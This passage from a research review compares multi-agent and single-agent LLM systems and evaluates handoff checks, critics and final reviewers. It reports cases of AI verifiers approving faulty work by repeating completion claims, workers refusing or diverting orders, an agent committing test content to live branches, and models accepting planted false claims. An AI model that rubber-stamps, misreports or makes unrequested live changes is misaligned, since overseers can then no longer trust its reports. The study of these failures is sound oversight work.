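A team that uses four times as much compute should be compared with a single agent given the same amount. *CodeTeam* (Wang et al., 2026) makes this comparison on building whole software projects. The team passed 48.25% of the counted tests and a single agent with matched computing time passed 45.80%, so the single agent achieved most of what the team did.

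*Evolving Agent Teams* (2026) reports a clearer advantage for teams in making existing software faster. After $300 of work on a program for one type of AI chip, a team had made it 2.13 times as fast and a single Claude Code agent 1.65 times. In a second project, on software that runs a language model on Mac computers, the two were close after $200. As on delta, the single agent did well on the measure it was given, leading on the workload it had been optimising, but the team led on two other workloads held back for testing.

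The strongest result against teams comes from customer service. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, compared a single agent with a team made up of an orchestrator that talked to a simulated customer, a worker that read and changed the database, and another that advised on company policy. The team could use up to four times as many tokens as a fairly long single-agent conversation. It did worse in 12 of 13 valid combinations of model and type of service and tied in the other, with an average loss of 28 points across the main comparison. When Yang and Shi removed the limit for three combinations, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

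The comparison was designed to test a rule from earlier research that teams help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time. In the two combinations where its success rate was clearly below that level, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower than the single agent.

Many of the losses began when the orchestrator handed work to the worker. Of 2,744 orders to change the database, the worker carried out only 25% exactly as written and refused or diverted 41%. Some orders named a tool that did not exist, and others used the wrong labels for the data. The orchestrator had never seen the definitions of the worker's tools. When Yang and Shi supplied them in a small trial, the worker carried out 13 of 18 orders exactly. Yang and Shi did not repeat the main comparison with this change. Part of the 28-point loss therefore came from leaving out information that the designers could have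 given the orchestrator.

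## Trials of checks at each handoff

Handoff checks can make an orchestrator less dependent on completion reports. Researchers have tried several kinds, which differ mainly in who writes the test and what evidence it can use.

### How VeriMAP attaches checks to a plan

Xu, Mitra and colleagues built VeriMAP, a system in which the agent that divides the task also decides how to test each part (*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, 2025).

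1. A planner reads the user's request and splits it into subtasks, which it arranges in a dependency graph. An arrow from one subtask to another means that the second needs a result from the first.
2. The planner writes an instruction for each subtask and names its inputs and outputs. Later subtasks refer to earlier results by these names.
3. It attaches checks to each subtask. Some are Python assertions, lines of code that stop with an error if a condition is false, such as a hotel price of at most $330. Where code can't test a quality, the planner writes a criterion for a language model to judge.
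4. A worker carries out the subtask. By default it sees its instruction and inputs but not the user's request.
5. The result must pass every check. If one fails, the worker tries again with the error message or the judge's explanation, for up to three attempts.
6. If all three fail, the planner receives the failed plan and the results around the failure, writes a new plan, and the work starts again from the beginning. VeriMAP allows up to five plans.

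Because of the last step, VeriMAP doesn't depend on workers being able to fill in the details of its first plan, unlike an orchestrator that divides a job only once.

### One subtask, from wrong answer to accepted output

Xu and colleagues illustrate the process with a competition problem about the equation

(1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0

The question is whether some number x is never a solution, whatever the value of a. Solving for a gives

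a = −(x⁴ + x³ − 2x²) / (x⁴ − 3x² − 4)

The only correct answer is 2, because it is the only x for which no value of a works. Both 2 and −2 make the denominator zero, so both need to be checked in the original equation. With x = 2, the equation reduces to 16 = 0, which is false for every a. With x = −2, it reduces to 0 = 0, which is true for every a.

The worker on the third subtask also accepted −2 at first. Its inputs included the result of the first subtask, and the planner had attached a Python check on which unknowns remained in an expression. The worker's first attempt failed this check. After receiving the error, the worker tried again, gave the correct answer and passed.

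Xu and colleagues compared this with a system called MAP-V, in which a language model judges each result against the subtask's instruction. The judge had only the second subtask's result to work from, and it accepted −2. The arrow from the first subtask to the third therefore mattered as well as the check, because it gave the checker the equation to compare the answer with.

### Gains from checking and from trying again

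The trial used five benchmarks. MultiHopRAG contains questions whose answers combine information from several news articles, HumanEval and BigCodeBench-Hard test Python programming, and GSM8K and Olympiads contain school and competition mathematics. GPT-4.1 planned, and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini did and judged the work. The table compares VeriMAP with a single GPT-4.1 agent, with MAP-V, and with MAP, which divides tasks without any checks.

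| System | MultiHopRAG | HumanEval | BigCodeBench-Hard | GSM8K | Olympiads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 68.4% | 90.2% | 36.5% | 91.8% | 40.8% |
| MAP | 67.0% | 78.9% | 28.4% | 57.2% | 21.4% |
| MAP-V | 77.6% | 89.0% | 28.4% | 87.0% | 29.0% |
| VeriMAP | 78.2% | 93.9% | 40.5% | 93.6% | 41.2% |
| VeriMAP, one pass | 75.4% | 91.2% | 31.1% | 89.2% | 32.0% |

With GPT-4.1 as both the planner and the single agent, VeriMAP had the highest score on every benchmark, but it beat the single agent by only 3 of 74 tasks on BigCodeBench-Hard and 2 of 500 on Olympiads. When OpenAI's o3 replaced GPT-4.1 in both roles, the lead on Olympiads grew to 9.8 points, but VeriMAP scored 6.4 points lower than the single agent on HumanEval. With Claude Sonnet 4, VeriMAP scored 64.6% on MultiHopRAG, while the single agent scored 84.4% and MAP-V 79.0%.

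Much of the benefit came from repeated attempts. In the one-pass version, where a failed check led to neither a retry nor a new plan, VeriMAP fell behind the single agent on three of the five benchmarks. It still beat a one-pass version of MAP-V by 2 to 8 points. Failed checks had no effect in either version, so this lead must come from better plans. Naming the outputs may have improved the plans, or the planner may divide a task more sensibly when it also has to say how to test each part.

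The checks cost roughly a tenth of a cent per task. On programming tasks, running Python assertions cost less than asking a language model to judge the results.

### What acceptance by the checks is worth

Xu and colleagues also counted how often the checks were wrong.

| Benchmark | VeriMAP: wrong but accepted | VeriMAP: right but rejected | MAP-V: wrong but accepted | MAP-V: right but rejected |
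|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG | 21.2% | 4.8% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| HumanEval | 2.1% | 18.6% | 13.5% | 0.7% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 23.0% | 21.6% | 71.6% | 0.0% |
| GSM8K | 6.4% | 0.4% | 12.8% | 1.8% |
| Olympiads | 55.4% | 1.0% | 65.4% | 1.4% |

These appear to be shares of all tasks. On BigCodeBench-Hard, for example, MAP-V's 28.4% solved and 71.6% wrongly accepted add up to 100%, though its HumanEval figures don't quite fit this reading. If the reading is right, MAP-V accepted every faulty program on BigCodeBench-Hard. VeriMAP's checks accepted 17 of 44 faulty programs and rejected 16 of 30 correct ones, so a program that passed was correct about 45% of the time. An accepted Olympiads answer was correct about 42% of the time, barely more than the 41.2% for all answers.

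The checks may have caught more errors than this suggests, because VeriMAP retries rejected work, and errors that a worker then corrects no longer count. But an orchestrator still can't rely on an accepted answer to a hard problem. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and current planners may write better checks.

### Checking web pages and training verifiers

When an agent uses a website, a checker usually has to rely on what the page shows. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) divided tasks on live websites into subgoals and asked a language model to judge each one. The model received the subgoal, the actions so far and a text version of the page, and decided whether the subgoal's *postcondition*, the state that should hold afterwards, was true.

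In one task, an agent had to find deals for the Great Escape park on the Six Flags website. It tried three times to choose the park from a menu and failed each time. The judge concluded that the agent had never selected the park. After failures like this, the agent can continue from the last successful subgoal or write a new plan.

One round of replanning substantially improved success for the main model, GPT-5 nano, but hardly helped Gemini 2.5 Flash. The experiment compared runs with and without replanning, not with and without the judge, so it doesn't measure how much the judge's checks helped. The researchers agreed with the judge in 41 of the 50 cases they inspected. Even with subgoals based on expert annotations, the agent completed the whole plan in only 38.5% of tasks, so the more common problem was that the agent could not do the work.

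In *VeriLA* (Sung, Kim and Zhang, 2025), practitioners defined each type of worker, such as one that subtracts numbers, along with its output format and the criteria for good work. A small statistical model then learned from human labels to predict whether a worker had failed. It used 26 features, including a language model's score on each criterion, the worker's confidence and the subtask's place in the plan.

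The predictions were 88% accurate on average across four sets of mathematics problems, and leaving out the criterion scores lowered accuracy most. But the test was easier than real use, because the researchers had removed invalid plans beforehand and filtered out outputs that were hard to label. On GSM8K, three people labelled each of 1,975 outputs with moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.41), and the researchers kept the 973 on which all three agreed. VeriLA therefore shows that a trained checker can recognise clear failures within a sound plan. If the plan asks for the wrong subtraction, a verifier that checks whether the worker followed its instruction may approve the answer.

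### Dividing work until every part is verifiable

Unlike VeriMAP and VeriLA, which have been tested, contract-first decomposition is still a proposal. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an orchestrator should delegate a subtask only if its result can be verified precisely. If the result is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the orchestrator should keep dividing the subtask until each piece matches an available verification method, such as a unit test or a formal proof. *DelegateEval* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to platforms whose agents serve outside clients, but does not test it.

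Some support comes from *Soteria* (2026), a system that formally verifies an agent's plan before the agent acts. On airline customer-service tasks, 38 of 60 plans passed when the planner had to write each plan as one piece, and 65 of 68 passed when it had a library of smaller plans that Soteria had already verified. Smaller pieces were thus easier to verify, although a verified plan doesn't guarantee that the finished work is what the customer requested.

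Tomašev and colleagues also propose making each agent in a delegation chain responsible for checking the work it delegates. Suppose agent A delegates to B, and B delegates part of the work to C. A has no agreement with C, so B must verify C's work and is accountable to A for it. B then submits its own result with a signed statement about C's. A verifies B's work and confirms that B checked C's properly.

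A signature proves who made a statement, but B may have signed without checking anything. In *TeamBench* (2026), agents assigned to verify a colleague's work accepted 49.4% of the faulty submissions on which they returned a verdict, or 22.3% if missing verdicts count as rejections. Some verifiers repeated the worker's claim of completion. Tomašev and colleagues propose having a trusted third party certify B's methods, but somebody then has to trust that party's work too.

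### What a handoff record should contain

A checker can do more with a record that connects a result to the original request and to evidence. The table uses the trip example to show five useful parts of such a record.

| Part | What the hotel worker's record could contain |
|---|---|
| Requirement | The user's words about the total budget, and the hotel's limit of $330 |
| Artefact | The booking itself, identified by its confirmation number |
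| Evidence that can be rerun | A lookup of that number, with the price and dates it returned |
| Known gaps | Nobody has checked the journey from the hotel to the concert hall |
| Version checked | The booking as it stood at 2:15 pm, before any later change |

The requirement should include the user's exact words because a paraphrase may already have lost a condition. Evidence that a checker can rerun is better than the worker's account of a test. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), whose tool *Veritas* writes checks for agent tasks, apply a similar rule: if both the messages and a database's final state bear on a requirement, the database state takes precedence.

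Veritas also marks a requirement as unchecked when no available evidence could settle it, rather than inventing a test. The record that *Omni-Decision* (2026) keeps for agents that answer questions about video likewise has separate fields for evidence the agent still needs and conflicts it hasn't resolved.

The version matters because a later change can make a check out of date, as when the flight in the trip example changed after the final check.

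Workers can also leave things out of their records. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) draws on earlier work to argue that a record written only by the party under audit can't show that nothing is missing. Zhu and Chang (2026) address this with *ClaimReceipt*, a system for auditing experiments with agents. Researchers commit to a list of planned runs before they start, and the auditor compares the results with that list. If the evidence is insufficient, the verdict can be "inconclusive". Similarly, an orchestrator that saves a list of 50 files before assigning them can notice when only 47 reviews come back.

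### Linking claims to evidence with LEDGER

Workers don't have to write all of this themselves. *LEDGER: Claim-to-Evidence Trace Graphs for Auditing LLM Agents* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) introduces a way to build a graph from the trace of an agent session. A program first extracts the messages, tool calls and results. A language model then groups them into steps and adds labelled links, such as "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reviewer can start from a claim in the final report and follow the links back to a file, the command that created it and any test that covered it.

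In one case study, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The function finds a shortest path that visits given points in order. The first version passed its tests. The agent then looked at how similar functions handle missing points, added a safeguard and wrote another test for it. The final report mentioned one passing test run. In the graph, a reviewer could see that the first run covered the order of the visits and the later test covered the safeguard.

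Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the model may group steps wrongly or draw the wrong links, so they keep the original records available. A mistaken "checked by" link could make untested work look tested. They demonstrate LEDGER on two sessions and don't measure whether it helps reviewers find more errors.

*Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (Chen, Yu and Wang, 2026) tests an agent on a related task, deciding whether the supplied evidence supports a factual claim. The agent sent back 1,270 of 1,435 claims with missing, mixed or contradictory evidence (89%), but also 295 of 900 supported claims (33%). The claims came from fact-checking collections, so the rates may differ for completion reports.

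### When the planner writes the wrong check

A planner that misunderstands the request can build the same mistake into the subtask and its check. If the planner reads a $1,000 budget for the trip as $1,000 for the hotel, the worker can spend too much on the hotel and still pass the check.

*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a partial defence in which only the orchestrator reads the request. The orchestrator copies each requirement word for word and adds a rule for it that a program can test. The program rejects any quotation not in the request, then tests the combined decision against the rules. In runs with the small model Qwen3-8B, the program caught 78.7% of decisions that violated a requirement, while a language model checking the same decisions caught 59.0%. Many of the runs included deliberate interference, so these rates do not represent ordinary use.

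When the researchers supplied a correct list of requirements, no violating decision got through, so the remaining errors came from the orchestrator's reading of the request. Quoting the request prevents invented requirements, but the orchestrator can still omit one or attach the wrong rule to a genuine quotation. Additional checks on the list, including one for completeness, rejected 11% to 46% of ordinary requests, depending on the model.

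A planner may also choose a criterion because it is easy to test. In *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (2026), a simulated robot passed its navigation check once it reached the target area, even if it was too far away to pick up or operate the object. Requiring the object to be within arm's reach exposed 12 more cases in which the next skill could not start. The stricter check also made the robot move closer to a radio and switch it on. This was the only one of ten tasks the robot completed, so most of the other obstacles remained.

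This is a risk for contract-first decomposition too. If a research summary is divided into checks on its length, citations and format, each part can be verified, but the checks don't show that the conclusion is right. The planner can ask what the next worker needs from the result, as the robot researchers did, and mark the rest as unchecked.

### The cost of strict checks

Stricter criteria tend to reject more good work. VeriMAP requires every check to pass, so if ten independent checks each wrongly reject 2% of good results, together they reject about 18% of them (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

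Zhang and colleagues found that the checks in their study erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions. Veritas, like VeriMAP's planner, writes its checks before it has seen any attempt at the task. Agreement between its verdicts and the official ones, measured by kappa, was 0.79 on customer-service tasks and 0.72 on SWE-bench Verified, but only 0.47 on a set of command-line tasks. To limit false rejections, Veritas makes each check as loose as it can while still separating correct results from incorrect ones. For instance, a check may test the type of an error message but not its exact wording. Checks at the end of a task can also reject correct work. One in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) rejected 17% of correct retail runs and 61% of invalid ones.

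A false rejection forces at least one more attempt, and in VeriMAP it can cause an entire plan to be discarded. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models when checking is worthwhile by giving each handoff a fixed token budget for the summary, the next agent's work, the check and one retry. Checking helps only if it prevents more failures than it causes by leaving fewer tokens for the work. Tomašev and colleagues likewise suggest skipping elaborate contracts for short, low-risk tasks.

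Even a perfect check at each handoff misses conflicts between parts that are each correct, as in the calculation with ten subtasks. VeriMAP's graph can catch some of these conflicts, because one subtask can take several earlier results as inputs. In the trip example, the planner could add a subtask that receives all three prices and checks that they total at most $1,000. This would catch the $1,040 itinerary before payment, provided the workers had only held the bookings. Like a contract, the added subtask covers only conflicts that the planner foresees, and the rest would have to be caught by a review of the combined trip.

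## Trials of reviewers that check the merged result

A reviewer that compares the merged result with the user's request can catch conflicts and omissions that handoff checks miss. Adding such a reviewer has improved results in most experiments, but reviewers miss many faults and sometimes reject good work.

### An end-to-end check, step by step

1. List the requirements from the user's original words, including any later messages. The orchestrator's plan may already have lost one.
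2. Freeze the merged version. Workers stop editing it, and the reviewer tests a copy.
3. Use the result as the user would, for example by running the program or following the itinerary from door to door.
4. Record the evidence for each requirement and mark it as met, failed or unchecked.
5. Give each failure to a named owner who may change every part involved.
6. After the repairs, freeze the new version and repeat the whole check, including the requirements that passed before.

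Researchers have tested parts of this procedure separately. The clearest evidence for the first step comes from *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (Farrag, 2026). Farrag planted nine defects in each of 47 software design documents. For each document, Farrag also wrote a conversation in which the developer had agreed what to build. In one case, the developer asks for chat commands to expire after 60 seconds, but the document gives five minutes. The document is clear, so a reviewer that reads only the document has no reason to object.

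| Planted defect | Found with the conversation | Found with the document alone |
|---|---|---|
| The document omits an agreed decision | 94.8% | 62.4% |
| The document contradicts a requirement stated only in the conversation | 98.3% | 0.2% |
| The document is faulty on its own terms | 87.5% | 88.4% |

The 0.2% follows from the design, since Farrag discarded contradictions that a reviewer could spot without the conversation. The first row is more informative because Farrag did not filter the omissions this way. The conversations were only about 2,000 words long, but in a smaller test with conversations of about 10,000 words, the reviewer still found 92% of the omitted decisions.

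The second step keeps the check from damaging the result. In one experiment, an agent had set up a server that published files from two branches of a Git project. When told to recheck its work, it committed test content to the live branches, left it there and failed the task. A run without the recheck passed. The sepsis experiment supports the fifth step, since a safety lead able to edit any file helped much more than reviews of each worker's module.

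### Three passing parts and a wrong total

In this invented example, a shop owner wants customers to be able to download their orders for any month as a spreadsheet. The total must match the one on the customer's account page. The orchestrator assigns three subtasks:

- The first worker writes a function that returns all orders between two given times.
- The second turns a list of orders into a spreadsheet whose total equals the sum of its rows.
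- The third adds a button for choosing a month and passes the month's start and end to the function.

Each part passes its tests. The reviewer then logs in as a test customer in New York who has placed three orders: $30 at 9 pm on 28 February, $200 on 10 March and $40 at 9 pm on 31 March. The account page shows $240 for March.

| Requirement | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Download orders as a spreadsheet | The reviewer clicked the button and opened the file | Met |
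| Any month | The reviewer tried only March | Other months unchecked |
| Same total as the account page | $230 in the file, $240 on the page | Failed |

The account page uses the customer's local time, but the button uses Coordinated Universal Time, so it dates a 9 pm order in New York to the next day. The March file therefore includes the February order and omits the last March order. The orchestrator had reduced "must match the account page" to "equals the sum of its rows", so a reviewer working from the orchestrator's plan would have approved the result.

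The third worker is responsible for the repair, because the button sets the start and end of the month. If this worker notices the missing $40 order and corrects only the end of the month, the file shows $30 + $200 + $40 = $270, and the check fails again. Once both ends use local time, the file shows $240.

### The ChatDev intervention

The best-known trial of a final check is in the MAST paper, where Cemri and colleagues report that a step verifying the high-level objective raised ChatDev's success rate by 15.6 percentage points. Their appendix gives a baseline of 25.0% on 32 small programming tasks, such as a chess game or a body-mass calculator. The new rate was 40.6%, an increase from 8 tasks to 13.

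The appendix also describes a change besides the check. ChatDev originally went through its phases once, in a fixed order. The new version repeated them until the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that the program satisfied every review, or until it reached a maximum number of rounds. The programming agents therefore got more attempts as well as a stricter check, and no comparison separated their effects.

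A gain of five tasks could also be due to chance. Even if the new version solved all eight tasks that the original solved, a change with no effect would produce five differences all in its favour about one time in 32. The evidence is weaker if the new version failed some of those eight. On HumanEval, where ChatDev already solved 89.6% of the tasks, the new version solved 91.5%.

Cemri and colleagues tried a verifier in a second system, AG2, on 200 mathematics problems with six repetitions. One agent solved each problem by reasoning, another wrote code, and a verifier compared their answers and decided when to stop. Accuracy rose from 84.3% to 88.8% with GPT-4o, but the rise from 84.8% to 85.5% with GPT-4 was not statistically significant. Rewriting the original prompt to include a verification section raised accuracy to 89.0% with GPT-4o and 89.8% with GPT-4, so the separate verifier offered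 no advantage over the rewritten prompt.

These trials used models from 2023 and 2024, so they are now mainly of historical interest. But they show that a reviewer's effect is hard to separate from that of the extra attempts that usually come with it.

### Adding and removing a reviewer

The most detailed recent comparison, *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), tested 17 ways of checking an agent's work with seven coding models. It used about 30 tasks each from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line jobs, and SWE-bench Verified, with three attempts per model. Without any added check, the agents solved 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks.

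In four of the designs, a separate model acted as a critic. It received the task and the agent's changes and could run its own tests on the result, but could not edit anything. The agent then made repairs based on the critic's findings. The table compares these designs with two in which the agent checked itself. Costs are relative to no added check and include the review and repairs.

| Check | Gain on Terminal-Bench | Cost | Gain on SWE-bench | Cost |
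|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instruction to verify the work | 3.3 points | 1.08× | 3.9 points | 0.94× |
| Software rejects completion and sends the agent back to work | 2.1 to 6.0 points | 1.60–1.76× | 4.1 to 6.2 points | 1.48–1.56× |
| Separate critic | 5.9 to 9.5 points | 1.13–1.25× | 3.9 to 6.6 points | 1.00–1.04× |

The critic was cheap partly because it used a less expensive model, Qwen3.7-Plus. On SWE-bench, the best critic design and the best self-checking design gained about the same, so the critic's main advantage was its lower price.

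In one run, the critic caught a bug that the agent's own tests had missed. The agent had translated a program from COBOL, an old business programming language, into Python. The critic tried a calculation with a negative result. The Python program wrote a minus sign, but the original program's data format had no room for one, so the record was malformed. The agent reproduced the error, fixed it and passed the official tests.

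These runs had one programmer and one critic, so they show what a final reviewer can do but not how well it catches conflicts between workers. Studies of multi-agent systems give more relevant evidence, usually by removing the reviewer from a finished system. In *ReCodeAgent* (2026), which translates whole software projects between programming languages, removing the validator agent reduced success on the tests by 30.3%, more than removing any other agent. In *An Evidence-Grounded Multi-Agent System for High-Level Bio-Robot Design* (2026), removing the review stage raised the number of false gaps from 3 to 10 over 50 queries. In one false gap, the system had already retrieved a genetic part but told the user that its library had none of that kind.

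Results are similar for long documents. *The Last Mile of Coding Agents for Long-Document Tasks* (2026) describes an agent that extracts eligibility criteria from clinical trial protocols. On 40 protocols, a verification loop raised the agent's F1 score from 65.4% to 73.1%. The gain was larger when the agent also had written guidance for the task, from 68.0% to 79.9%, perhaps because the guidance described a correct extraction.

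All of these experiments share ChatDev's problem. Removing a reviewer also removes its feedback and the repairs that follow, so the experiments measure the combined value of review, feedback and repair.

### Reading the report, reading the work and running it

A reviewer can rely on the workers' reports, read their work, or run it. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied reviewers that mostly read. Agents reviewed 1,800 code changes, each containing a bug confirmed by a human developer, without being told that a bug existed. Claude Opus 5 named the known bug in its first five comments in 71.9% of the 1,000 open-source cases, and each review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, did so in 47.7%. Detection was up to 25.5% lower on a company's private code, where reviewers more often needed knowledge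 of the wider project.

Across six leading models, 95.6% of the reviews opened the file with the bug, but only 56.2% identified the bug. The agents spent three-quarters of their turns reading and searching, and only 8% running code. They did worse on large changes and on bugs that weren't visible in the changed lines. Both weaknesses matter for reviews of merged work, which is larger than any of its parts and often fails because of two decisions in different files.

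Running the program can expose such faults even if the reviewer doesn't connect those decisions. In one review of yt-dlp, a video downloader, Opus 5 retrieved about 25 archived web pages and ran the new code on them. The code worked on only two of the nine livestream pages it tested. *FactReview* (2026) is a system that checks the claims in research papers. On 28 papers with published code, it wrongly accepted 6.5% of claims when it could run the code and 8.0% when it could not. The difference is small, but running a paper's code settles only some of its claims.

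Reports are the weakest evidence because the reviewer may believe them without checking. Yang and colleagues describe a change to Selenium, a tool that controls web browsers, in which a condition was wrong. The author's description and a comment in the code both stated what the condition was supposed to do, and every model approved the change. A worker's completion report can mislead a final reviewer in the same way. As a precaution, the reviewer can test the result before reading the report.

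Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested a milder version of this idea. Some critics worked from the task alone, while others also used the agent's assumptions and claims to help decide what to test. Neither approach was consistently better. But all the critics could run the result, so a false claim could do less harm.

### Fresh and shared context

Reviewers often start in a new conversation so that the reasoning behind the work does not influence them. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with 30 pieces of code, documents and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote and reviewed all 30 pieces.

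| Review | Share of findings that matched a planted error | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| New session, with only the work | 31.5% | 27.1% |
| Same session, first review | 26.2% | 28.3% |
| New session, with the work and the original prompt | 27.4% | 21.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% |

Reviewing in a new session was clearly better than reviewing twice in the same session, but not clearly better than reviewing once in the same session. Song claimed both advantages in the first version of the paper, but later excluded one set of results because its records could not be verified. Without those results, the advantage over a single review was no longer statistically significant. The detection rates are probably too low, because a program matched findings to errors by line number and shared keywords and could miss correct findings that were worded differently.

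Showing the reviewer the original prompt did not help in Song's experiment, whereas showing it the conversation helped a lot in Farrag's. This is probably because the errors in Song's experiment were mostly visible in the work itself, such as wrong facts and contradictions, while many of those in Farrag's depended on what the developer had asked for. Farrag's reviewers also all started in new sessions, so a reviewer can have a fresh context and still receive the user's full request.

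It is less clear whether the reviewer should also receive the workers' traces. In the critic experiment by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, adding the trace raised the average gain on Terminal-Bench from about 6 points to 9, but made no consistent difference on SWE-bench. The researchers also asked human judges to compare games, data explorers and other visual products made with and without a critic. The judges preferred the reviewed version more often in every design, but by a smaller margin when the critic had seen the trace. Reading traces also made the critic 29% to 43% more expensive on the two coding benchmarks.

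### The self-correction illusion

Starting a new session also changes whose work the model appears to be reviewing. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect in *The Self-Correction Illusion*. They inserted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own reasoning and kept 30 tasks in which the model continued without correcting it. They then asked the model to audit its reasoning. In the other conditions, they also repeated the same claim as a user message, a tool result or a memory entry.

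| Model, on arithmetic | Rejected the claim in its own reasoning | Rejected it with the most effective outside label |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 86.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 16.7% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 90.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.3% | 93.3% |

At least one outside label produced a significant increase in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning raised the rate by only 6.7 points, so simply drawing attention to the claim doesn't explain the increases.

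The label hardly affected the final answers. Models often recalculated the correct value without mentioning that the earlier one was wrong. The omission matters more for a reviewer, which must identify the error so that someone else can fix it, than for an agent solving a problem alone.

The task was still easier than an ordinary review because the researchers pointed the model to the false claim. A one-sentence instruction also removed much of the protection. A model accepted a false memory entry 3.3% of the time by default, but 70% of the time when told to treat the memory as true and not verify it. An orchestrator that introduces the merged work as "already checked by the workers" could have a similar effect.

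Models sometimes correct themselves. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that every model tested recovered from some of the errors planted in its reasoning, although the errors caused nearly all the models to solve fewer problems. The gap may also be closing in reasoning models. In a small check by Chen, Su and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 rejected every false claim, wherever it appeared.

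### Different models with the same blind spots

There is only weak evidence that a reviewer built on a different model makes different mistakes. Yang and colleagues combined several independent reviews and compared panels that used only GPT-5.6 Sol with a panel that used three different models. The table separates bugs that developers had found before accepting the change from those they found afterward.

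| Reviewer | Found of the earlier bugs | Found of the later bugs | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT-5.6 Sol review | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.77 |
| The same, with a request to be comprehensive | 71.3% | 54.0% | $1.59 |
| Three GPT-5.6 Sol reviews | 68.0% | 53.6% | $6.31 |
| Three reviews by different models | 66.8% | 52.8% | $6.24 |
| Five GPT-5.6 Sol reviews | 70.4% | 53.6% | $9.77 |

The mixed panel did no better than the single-model panel of the same size. A single reviewer with a better instruction beat every panel at a fraction of the cost, though the instruction added little for Opus 5, which already reported more findings.

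The critic experiment is also inconclusive. The critic came from the Qwen family, as did two of the seven coding models. Averaged over the four designs, these two gained 12.6 points on Terminal-Bench, compared with 5.7 for the other five. On SWE-bench, the two Qwen models gained less than the others, 2.6 points compared with 6.5.

Plans for highly reliable agents often assume that errors are independent anyway. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) calculate that if five agents each make an error 5% of the time, a majority vote is wrong in only 0.11% of cases. They work for Lyzr, which sells agent software. As in the calculation with ten subtasks, shared errors limit this benefit. If a tenth of each agent's errors come from a misunderstanding that all five share, the vote fails at least 0.5% of the time. The Selenium case was a shared error of this kind, and running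 the program in a browser could have exposed it.

### Superficial approval and needless rejection

Cemri and colleagues found that many verifiers only checked whether the code compiled or still contained "TODO" comments, despite prompts that asked for a more thorough check. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) describes three ways its own software could record a failed review as a success. In one, the reviewer program had crashed but still returned a properly formatted verdict. An orchestrator should therefore confirm that the reviewer received the complete result and finished its work before counting an approval.

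Reviewers can also make the opposite error and reject correct work. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty solution, and asked whether the code met the requirement. The models could not run any code. They often rejected correct solutions, and did so more often when the prompt also asked them to explain the problem and propose a fix. Jin and Chen suggest testing both the original code and the proposed fix before accepting a model's objection.

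Other studies provide little evidence about false rejections. In Farrag's experiment, a single reviewer reported an average of 23 findings per document, about 18 of which matched no planted defect. Some of these may have been real problems already in the document, but someone would have to read them all.

Reviewers can also lack a clear standard. Veritas has a component that supplies company rules the user's request does not state. When Zhang and colleagues removed it, Veritas's agreement with the official verdicts on customer-service tasks fell from a kappa of 0.79 to 0.47, but its agreement on SWE-bench Verified did not change. The user's request is the right starting point for a list of requirements, but in some fields a reviewer also needs the rules that apply to everyone.

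Several kinds of review made results worse:

- Agents that had to recheck their own work before finishing did worse than agents with no added check in 27 of 112 combinations of model, benchmark and design. With a separate critic, this happened in 5 of 56, and the largest loss was 3.4 points.
- In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), an agent solved 75.5% of its tasks alone but only about 70% when told to propose varied actions for a verifier to choose from. Checking every step without telling the agent raised success to 76.2% at best, at more than twice the cost.
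- A five-stage review built by Google took five times as long as one review in Farrag's experiment and found fewer planted defects, 44.9% compared with 50.4%.
- When Yang and colleagues let a reviewer divide its work among subagents, it found fewer of the earlier bugs (61.9% instead of 65.6%) but more of the later ones (55.0% instead of 49.0%), at more than three times the cost.

### The cost of finding a fault late

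A final check can find a fault too late to repair it. In one run of the critic experiment, an agent had to write a program that cancels several jobs at once. The critic confirmed that some jobs did not clean up properly after cancellation, but the agent reached its 45-minute limit before finishing a repair. Reviews that finished too late caused similar losses in the coding products that used subagents.

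When the software rejected an agent's work early enough to leave time for repairs, the average gain from self-checking rose from 2.1 to 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench and from 4.1 to 6.2 on SWE-bench. A team could apply this by merging a rough version halfway through the available time and running the end-to-end check on it, then again on the final version.

Repeating the review also helps at first. On Terminal-Bench, agents solved 62.7% of the tasks after one round of review and repair, 65.6% after two and 66.1% after four. When four critics reviewed the same version at once, followed by a single round of repairs, agents solved 65.8% of the tasks, and the process cost 19% less than four successive rounds. But parallel critics all examine the version before repairs, so they can't replace the repeat check that caught the $270 total in the spreadsheet example.

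## Evidence from deployed agents and their developers

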